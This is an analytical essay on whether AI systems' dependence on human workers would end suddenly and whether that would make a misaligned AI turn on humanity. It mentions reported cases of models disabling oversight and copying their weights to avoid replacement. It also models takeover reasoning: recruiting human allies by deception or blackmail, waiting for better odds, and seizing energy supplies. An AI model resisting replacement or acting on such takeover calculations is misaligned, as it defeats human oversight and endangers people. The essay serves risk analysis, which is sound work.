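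Whether a function is essential depends on the design and scale of the system. But designs can change faster when people are there to help, so an AI that lost its people before it had redesigned its machines would be stuck with the functions its existing machines require.

### Doing a job badly

The weakest of the four premises is that machines either can or cannot do a job. Firms leave some machines unused because people do the job better, and those machines would become useful if the people disappeared.

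Suppose machines are as good as people at nine of an economy's ten equally important tasks and 1,000 times worse at the tenth. With nine units of capital, one unit of labour, A = 1 and σ = 0.5, the economy produces 10 units. People do all of the tenth task, so the machines that could do it go unused.

Without people, the economy would have to put 78% of its machines on the tenth task. Output would fall by 95%, to about 0.55 units, which is catastrophic but not zero. If tasks could not replace one another at all (σ = 0), output would be 0.09 units.

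The table shows how output without people changes as machines get better at the tenth task, with σ = 0.5 and 5% of machines wearing out each year (own calculation). Output with people is 10 in every row.

| Machines' productivity at the tenth task, compared with people's | Output without people | Yearly growth in machines if 20% of output goes into new ones | Yearly growth in machines if all of it does |
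|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | −5% | −5% |
| one millionth | 0.0009 | −5% | −5% |
| one thousandth | 0.55 | −3.8% | 1.1% |
| one hundredth | 2.5 | 0.5% | 23% |
| one tenth | 6.1 | 8.5% | 63% |
| equal | 9 | 15% | 95% |

Output without people now rises gradually instead of jumping. Cotra's milestones, which coincided in the standard model, now occur at different points. The economy reaches adequacy as soon as machines can do the tenth task at all, and parity when they are still 441 times worse than people at it.

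Self-sufficiency still has a threshold, because the stock of machines must not shrink. If a fifth of output goes into new machines, the economy can sustain itself once its machines are no more than 121 times worse than people at the tenth task. An AI population with no consumers to supply could reinvest much more. If it reinvested everything, machines 1,276 times worse than people would suffice (own calculations). The 121-fold threshold comes after parity, so an economy can depend more on its AIs than on its people and still be unable to survive without the people.

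Near the threshold, the stock of machines changes by only a fraction of a percent a year, shrinking just below it and growing just above it, so economies on either side reach opposite outcomes only after a very long time.

Repair works in much the same way. Lee's example is a humanoid robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If robots can work for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair, including the new parts, takes 20 hours of robot work, they spend a fifth of their time repairing one another. If each repair takes 100 hours, they have no time left for anything else (own calculation).

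The example depends on whether "1,000 times worse" means slower or less precise. A thousand slow robots can dig as much ore as one fast miner. But clumsy robots cannot align a mirror that needs a steady hand, however many there are, and a chip factory whose machines are slightly imprecise makes no working chips. The all-or-nothing picture is therefore much more plausible for chip-making than for mining or building.

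### Living on stocks

Even if machines cannot do an essential function at all, losing it need not stop everything immediately. If nobody made new chips, the existing ones would keep working until they failed.

Suppose the AIs' chips fail at a steady rate and last six years on average. Without replacements, 19% of them would still work after ten years and 4% after twenty. Cotra suggests that the AIs could multiply early on by rewriting their own code to fit more copies on each chip. An efficiency gain of 18% a year would offset the failures, and larger gains would keep the number of copies rising as chips failed (own calculations). Such gains would eventually run out, as Cotra notes.

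Stocks do not make an AI self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, but they give it time to become so. It would have to take over the missing function before the stocks run out. Redwood Research's forecast for the physical industry behind AI allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories after people are gone. Its median date is late 2034, and it also requires AIs to be better at winning wars.

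Stocks would last longer for some functions than for others. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. After twenty years, very few of the AIs' chips would be left to do this work. A power failure would leave much less time, unless the data centres had their own supply and robots to maintain it.

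Kaveh (2026), a physicist, argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that scenarios in which AI kills everyone treat the physical world like a computer that someone can hack, as if a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the planner. This is a good reason to expect a slow build-up, but much of it could happen while people were still moving the materials.

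### Dependencies that nobody knows about

An AI might also be wrong about what it needs. Some jobs are so small or rare that nobody lists them, such as resetting a valve after a flood or phoning the one engineer who remembers how a machine was wired. People do these jobs without thinking, and an AI might not learn that it needs them done until everyone is gone.

These gaps make the threshold harder to reach. If an AI population needed 1,000 functions and the risks of a gap in each were independent, it would have to be about 99.99% sure that it could perform each function to be 90% sure that it could perform them all. If it could fix nine out of ten gaps before its stocks ran out, being 99.9% sure of each function would be enough (own calculation).

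AI Impacts argues that an AI could be confident it no longer needed people only if it had tested its ability to recreate the whole supply chain. Without that test, it would be risking its future on untested skills, which makes little sense for an AI with long-term goals. People could detect such a test much more easily than a hidden goal, because making chips and running a power grid are hard to conceal.

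A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post objects that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. One such solution is to let companies do the testing. Cotra expects companies to train AI on chip engineers' unwritten knowledge because automating that work would be profitable. By the time machines ran most of the industry, years of ordinary production would have revealed many of the gaps.

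Ordinary production cannot reveal every way an AI still depends on people. A factory that runs for a month with nobody inside still relies on human suppliers, and on people who would come if it caught fire. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people do odd jobs, and nobody, perhaps not even the AIs, is sure how replaceable those people are.

### Whether the last functions fall together

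How abruptly an AI stops needing people also depends on whether it takes over their last functions one at a time or all at once. Cotra and Lee disagree about this, and therefore about when the dependence will end.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. That month she also put the chance at 2.5% by the end of 2026, according to a summary by the EA Forum Team. In *Asterisk*, she repeats the ten-year forecast. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, gives a median of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance it will never happen.

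Lee bases his forecast mainly on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, but predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard. Lee thinks producing the 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots needed would take 10 to 20 years, even after someone builds one with all the abilities of a human body.

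Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. She compares physical work with mental work. People first wrote special programs for mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at about the same time. Special-purpose machines have likewise taken over some physical jobs since the 1700s, and she expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the rest together, either because they were trained on those jobs or because they can work them out from textbooks and by trial and error.

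This difference between brains and bodies affects how gradual the change is more than their dates do. If robots mainly lack intelligence, one better model could improve every robot already in use, and robots could take over many functions within a year or two. If they mainly lack good hands and durable joints, factories have to build each improvement, and robots are more likely to take over the functions one by one.

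The number of robots needed also matters. If makers produced 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made a million after about 7 years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. Tripling production every year would get them to 100 million after 9 years (own calculation, ignoring robots that wear out). So Cotra's ten years are possible even on Lee's lower figure, but only if production grows extremely fast. The research group Epoch AI finds that production of humanoids is growing faster than that of many other products did at a similar stage. It warns that the numbers are tiny and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because most of the robots can do little useful work.

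Other forecasters fall between Cotra and Lee. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He nevertheless expects that in 2027 AI will control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Lee also doubts that firms would have much reason to automate the last part of each job. He expects them to bolt a cheap, specialised robot to the factory floor and employ a person to bring it parts and repair it. Machines would do 95% to 99% of the work, and firms would expand by adding both robots and people. If one attendant earns $50,000 a year and looks after 100 robots, replacing the attendant would save only $500 a year per robot (own calculation). The firm would gain little, but the AI population could not be self-sufficient until someone automated the attendant's work.

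Collier and Cotra reply that a shortage of people already limits chip production. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and countries that try to build their own chip factories run short of trained workers. Robots that could do this work would let production expand, which would be worth far more than the workers' wages. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that these countries lack the Taiwanese engineers' knowledge rather than workers for routine tasks. An AI that acquired that knowledge would remove the constraint on production and still leave people doing the odd jobs.

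Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone AI companies reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. A lab milestone also won't suddenly make an AI independent of people, at least while it runs on ordinary chips and machines, because someone still has to build the robots and install them in the mines.

Both Cotra and Lee expect weaker forms of independence to come first. An AI might have all the knowledge needed to run its industry but still need people to do the physical work, wearing cameras and following its instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. When Cotra asks whether a thousand people would be enough, he says it would take far more, probably tens of millions. Any willing adult could do much of this work, whereas today's AI also needs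 people with rare skills.

Cotra would like someone to estimate how many people today's AI systems need and track that number over time. She guesses it is in the tens of millions. If it started at 30 million and halved every year, it would reach 1,000 in about 15 years and one in another 10. If it fell tenfold every year, it would reach 1,000 in about four and a half years and one in another three (own calculation). She thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI might find a thousand who would work for it willingly or under threat.

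## Would ending the last dependence change an AI's behaviour abruptly?

Even if an AI's need for people ended at one identifiable moment, the danger to people would rise suddenly only if the AI then behaved differently. The growth models cannot settle this, because the machines in them have no goals. The second half of the analogy therefore needs three more premises:

5. While any essential function needs people, a misaligned AI that destroyed or disabled humanity would destroy itself.
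6. Taking over the last such function removes this restraint.
7. So the danger rises suddenly at that point.

### Needing workers without needing humanity

Premise 5 holds for an AI that kills everyone. In her essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or "they would be taking themselves down with us". But she thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work for them.

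Suppose AI systems need 30 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess for today, and each worker relies on nine other people for food, medicine and everything else. The AI systems then need 300 million people, less than 4% of humanity (own calculation), and this need gives them no reason to spare the rest.

In practice the restraint would be stronger, because an AI could not easily kill so selectively. A pandemic or a nuclear war would kill chip engineers along with everyone else and wreck the supply chains they work in. But an AI that took control without mass killing would avoid this problem.

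It would also have several ways to get people to work for it. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, suggests that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises to treat them well after a takeover. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs' headquarters would officially belong to people. AIs could also pay for work, since many workers don't know or ask what their employer is ultimately trying to do.

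An AI may therefore stop needing humanity's goodwill long before it stops needing people. Suppose one working-age adult in 100,000, or about 50,000 people, would knowingly work for an AI that had turned against everyone else. If the number of workers the AI needs halves every year from 30 million, it reaches 50,000 about 16 years before it reaches one (own calculation). During those years, the AI would still depend on people, but the rest of humanity could not stop it by refusing to work. The gap could be shorter, because the volunteers would have to live near the right mines and power stations or be willing to move there. It could also be longer if the AI used threats to make other people work.

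### An AI that would accept its own destruction

Premise 5 also assumes that the AI cares what happens to it later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in the way people usually fear. One is a long enough time horizon, because an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for extra computers that would take an hour to hack into.

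A short horizon removes most of an AI's motive for a takeover, but also the restraint that comes from needing people. An AI that cares only about the next month loses nothing if its chips wear out over the next six years. The same is true of an AI that follows the orders of someone who wants mass death, or one whose only goal is to stop a rival system from ever running. Any of these AIs could attack at any level of automation.

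So premise 5 applies mainly to AIs with long-term goals that they must survive to achieve. Some evidence suggests that AIs act to preserve themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight or to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. This shows that an AI may resist replacement, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would hold back from an attack because it had worked out its dependence on the chip supply chain.

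### Power and independence

On the day machines take over the last essential function, the AI has the same chips, robots and energy as the day before, so it is no more likely to defeat people, although it could now survive without them if it did.

Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity rests on their numbers and resources. He supposes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earn money to rent more computers. This calculation does not depend on whether people or robots repair the power stations.

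The one serious obstacle he sees is that people could attack or switch off the main data centres. The AIs would therefore need property they could defend or hide. Human workers would be part of this obstacle if they could shut off the electricity, so independence from them can add to an AI's power. But it does so gradually, as robots replace the people at each switch.

Cotra expects AI to become barely self-sufficient well before it could easily take over. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that takeover would be trivial once people only got in the way of AI production, because every country would by then rely on a fully automated military.

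Power and independence could therefore arrive in either order.

| | People could still defeat the AI | The AI could defeat people |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI needs people** | It would probably lose, and killing everyone would be fatal to it | It can take control, but must keep some workers alive |
| **The AI can do without people** | It could outlive people, but not beat them | It can kill everyone and survive |

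If the AI becomes able to defeat humanity while it still needs human workers, it can take control early and automate the remaining work afterwards. Once independent, it could kill people who had already lost control. If it becomes independent first, not much changes until it is strong enough to win. Premise 7 fits well only if the AI could already defeat humanity and has held back solely because it needs workers.

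### Worse off alone

An AI that can only just survive without people would also lose a great deal if they were gone. The previous section described an economy whose machines are as good as people at nine of ten tasks and much worse at the tenth. The table shows how long that economy would take to recover from losing its people (own calculation, with σ = 0.5 and 5% of machines wearing out each year).

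| Machines' productivity at the tenth task, compared with people's | Output without people, as a share of output with them | Years to regain the lost output if all output goes into new machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,276 | 4.5% | never |
| 1/1,000 | 5.5% | about 280 |
| 1/100 | 25% | 7 |
| 1/10 | 61% | 1 |
| equal | 90% | less than 1 |

In the first row, the economy is only just self-sufficient, so the AI has nothing left to spend on its goals. If it kept the people and received even 5% of what they and the machines produced together, it would have more output to use than if it killed them and kept everything.

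In the standard model, the output machines can produce without people jumps at complete automation, and so does an AI's reward for acting alone. If machines improve gradually at the last task, the reward also grows gradually, and most of that growth comes after the AI stops needing people.

A very patient AI might still accept the loss. It could improve its machines during the lean years, and it might care more about whether people could stop it later than about a few poor decades.

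### The probability at which an AI would act

An AI would not know for certain that it could survive alone. Suppose it gets a value of U from continued cooperation, V if it acts alone and really is independent, and 0 if it acts alone and turns out to need people after all. If p is the probability that it is independent, acting alone is worth pV on average. The AI therefore acts when

p > U/V

A gradual change in p can cause a sudden change in the AI's behaviour. With U at 60 and V at 100, the AI turns on people once p exceeds 60%. Suppose p starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points a year as robots take over more work. The AI cooperates for twelve years and turns on people in the thirteenth, although its machines changed no more that year than in any other.

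That change may come before or after the AI becomes independent. If independence comes in year 15, this AI acts two years too soon and destroys itself along with its victims. An AI with a U/V of 0.1 would act in year 3, and one with a U/V of 0.9 would wait until year 19 (own calculations). So an AI's need for people protects them only if the AI recognises that need and has enough to lose.

New information could make p jump. If a company ran its whole chip supply chain for a year without human help, p might rise from 40% to 95% within that year. Any AI with U/V between those figures would change its decision, even if it had been independent for years. People would also see that the supply chain had run without human help, though, and could treat it as a warning.

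U/V could also be extremely small. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes an AI that values only cat videos and can make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person could make 100 a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the person's energy even if its chance of success were only one in 50,000. If the future were longer or the AI more efficient, it would accept even worse odds.

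That example includes the AI's chance of winning, which the simple rule leaves out. If q is the probability that the AI wins, it attacks when p × q exceeds U/V. With U/V at 0.5 and q at 0.4, the AI would not attack even if it were certain of its independence (p = 1). If q later rose above 0.5, the AI would attack, perhaps many years after it had stopped needing people (own calculation).

Carlsmith adds that failure may be much worse for an AI than getting nothing, and that the AI may dislike what it would have to do to succeed. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. She has to weigh the money against her present job, life on the run, the lying involved and the risk of prison. If failure has a value of −F to the AI, the threshold becomes (U + F)/(V + F). With U at 20 and V at 100, the AI acts once its chance of success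 passes 20% if F is 0, 60% if F is 100 and 84% if F is 400 (own calculation).

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for expecting a takeover makes these considerations nearly irrelevant by assuming that the AI could win easily in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a method it doesn't mind, so even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough to motivate a takeover. The assumption is about the AI's power, and an AI that powerful could take control while it still needed workers.

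### Waiting for better odds

The simple rule compares acting now with cooperating for ever, but an AI could also cooperate for another year and then decide. Waiting is attractive if the AI's chances of success are improving, but risky if its developer might replace it in the meantime.

Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year, V is 100, and p rises by 5 percentage points a year until it reaches 100%. Each year there is some chance that the developer replaces the AI, which then gets nothing more. The table compares the two rules (own calculation).

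| Chance of replacement each year | Acts at, if the only alternative is cooperating for ever | Acts at, if it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% |

A secure AI waits until it is certain, so in this example it acts close to the day of independence or after it, as premise 7 predicts. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon gambles much earlier.

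Karnofsky also expects AIs to wait. He compares them to a population whose members don't make hopeless attacks on their government alone, but wait until they see a chance to win together. He notes that people in revolutions quickly go from not fighting to fighting. A commenter replies that people would have a strong common interest in fighting back once they saw warning signs. But there might be few signs, because an AI waiting for better odds would behave just like one that never intended to attack.

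How abrupt the change would be also depends on how much the AIs differ. If 1,000 different systems had thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 50 of them would turn on people in each year that p rose by 5 points. The first ones would probably alert everyone. If the systems were instead 1,000 copies of one model with the same information, they would all turn on people in the same year (own calculation).

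### Whether trade would keep paying

Salib and Goldstein make a detailed case that AIs could keep trading with people. They begin with a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If only one does, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both do, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

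The need for human workers changes this game. If an AI that attacks gets its payoff only when it turns out to be independent, it does better by leaving people alone, as long as p is below 60% and they leave it alone too. If it expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking first or fighting back, because otherwise it gets nothing (own calculation). Dependence on people therefore restrains an AI only if it trusts them not to shut it down.

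Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace more valuable by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. At present, an AI's owner can take everything the AI earns and can delete the AI at will. With these rights, AIs and humans could make many small trades that courts would enforce, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. In the decision example, the rights raise U.

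They write that if the players valued the future less than the present, cooperation would generally still win out, but only after more trades. But if each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total has a limit, however many trades there are. That limit exceeds 5,000 only if the percentage is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would rather attack (own calculation).

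Their result also requires that neither side knows when the trading will end. If both sides could foresee the date when people would have nothing left to sell, each would want to attack just before it. Expecting this, each would want to attack earlier still, and so on back to the start. A foreseeable end to an AI's dependence could therefore cause a conflict years in advance. People might start it, since their position would weaken every year.

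Whether people would ever run out of things to sell depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI could hire people to look after its servers even if robots did the job better, for the same reason the hotel in the earlier example keeps its receptionist.

Suppose a robot needs one hour of chip time and one unit of energy to do a repair, while a person needs no chips but uses five units of energy for food, heating and travel. If an hour of chip time costs $10 and a unit of energy costs 10 cents, the robot costs $10.10 and the person 50 cents, so the AI hires the person. If the two prices are swapped, the robot still costs $10.10, but the person costs $50 (own calculation, with invented prices). Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

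*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that even useful workers may be worth less than the resources they occupy. Comparative advantage did not save horses after cars arrived, and Europeans who reached the Americas did not always find trading with the inhabitants more profitable than taking their land. The usual textbook calculation assumes that both sides will go on existing, which is in doubt here.

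Some evidence supports the hopeful view. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these trading partners could not copy themselves or learn to do all of each other's work, so the evidence applies much better to an AI that still benefits from human work than to one that does not.

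An AI might also keep people in case they became useful later. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares this to people looking after bees. It is a sensible precaution, since extinction is irreversible and the AI might have overlooked some way it still needed people. But keeping people for this reason might require only a small captive population.

### Losing influence gradually

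People could also lose control without any attack or plot by an AI. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies look after their staff partly because they would struggle without them. The argument for gradual disempowerment is that these pressures weaken as machines replace people, so institutions slowly stop serving human interests, without much changing on any single day.

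Growiec and Prettner combine this with the sudden view. They call the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work a threshold, because people then go from complementing machines to competing with them. Their two main reasons for expecting AI to take over are that AI trained to earn rewards will probably seek resources and power, and that firms with slow human managers lose customers to competitors that hand their decisions to AI. Neither reason is that AI has stopped needing people. Firms could give up control one decision at a time, while people still did much of the physical work.

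*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states have less reason to serve citizens whose work has no economic value, but doubts that the leaders of governments and top AI companies would lose power unless AI was misaligned. If AI was not misaligned, ordinary people might still lose their influence to a small group of other people. It also doubts that culture would necessarily turn against human interests, because people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

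The sudden and gradual views partly concern different kinds of influence. A single worker's bargaining power can collapse along with wages long before automation is complete. In the model, people keep their collective power to stop the economy until machines can run it alone. In practice, this collective power would fade too, because an AI that needed fewer workers could replace strikers more easily.

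People could try to preserve their power by keeping some essential function in human hands, such as the final step in making chips. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people could keep human decision-makers in place for long, because anyone who automated those decisions would gain an advantage. The same pressure would apply to a chip factory. The arrangement could also fail if an AI paid, deceived or threatened the few people who still did the work.
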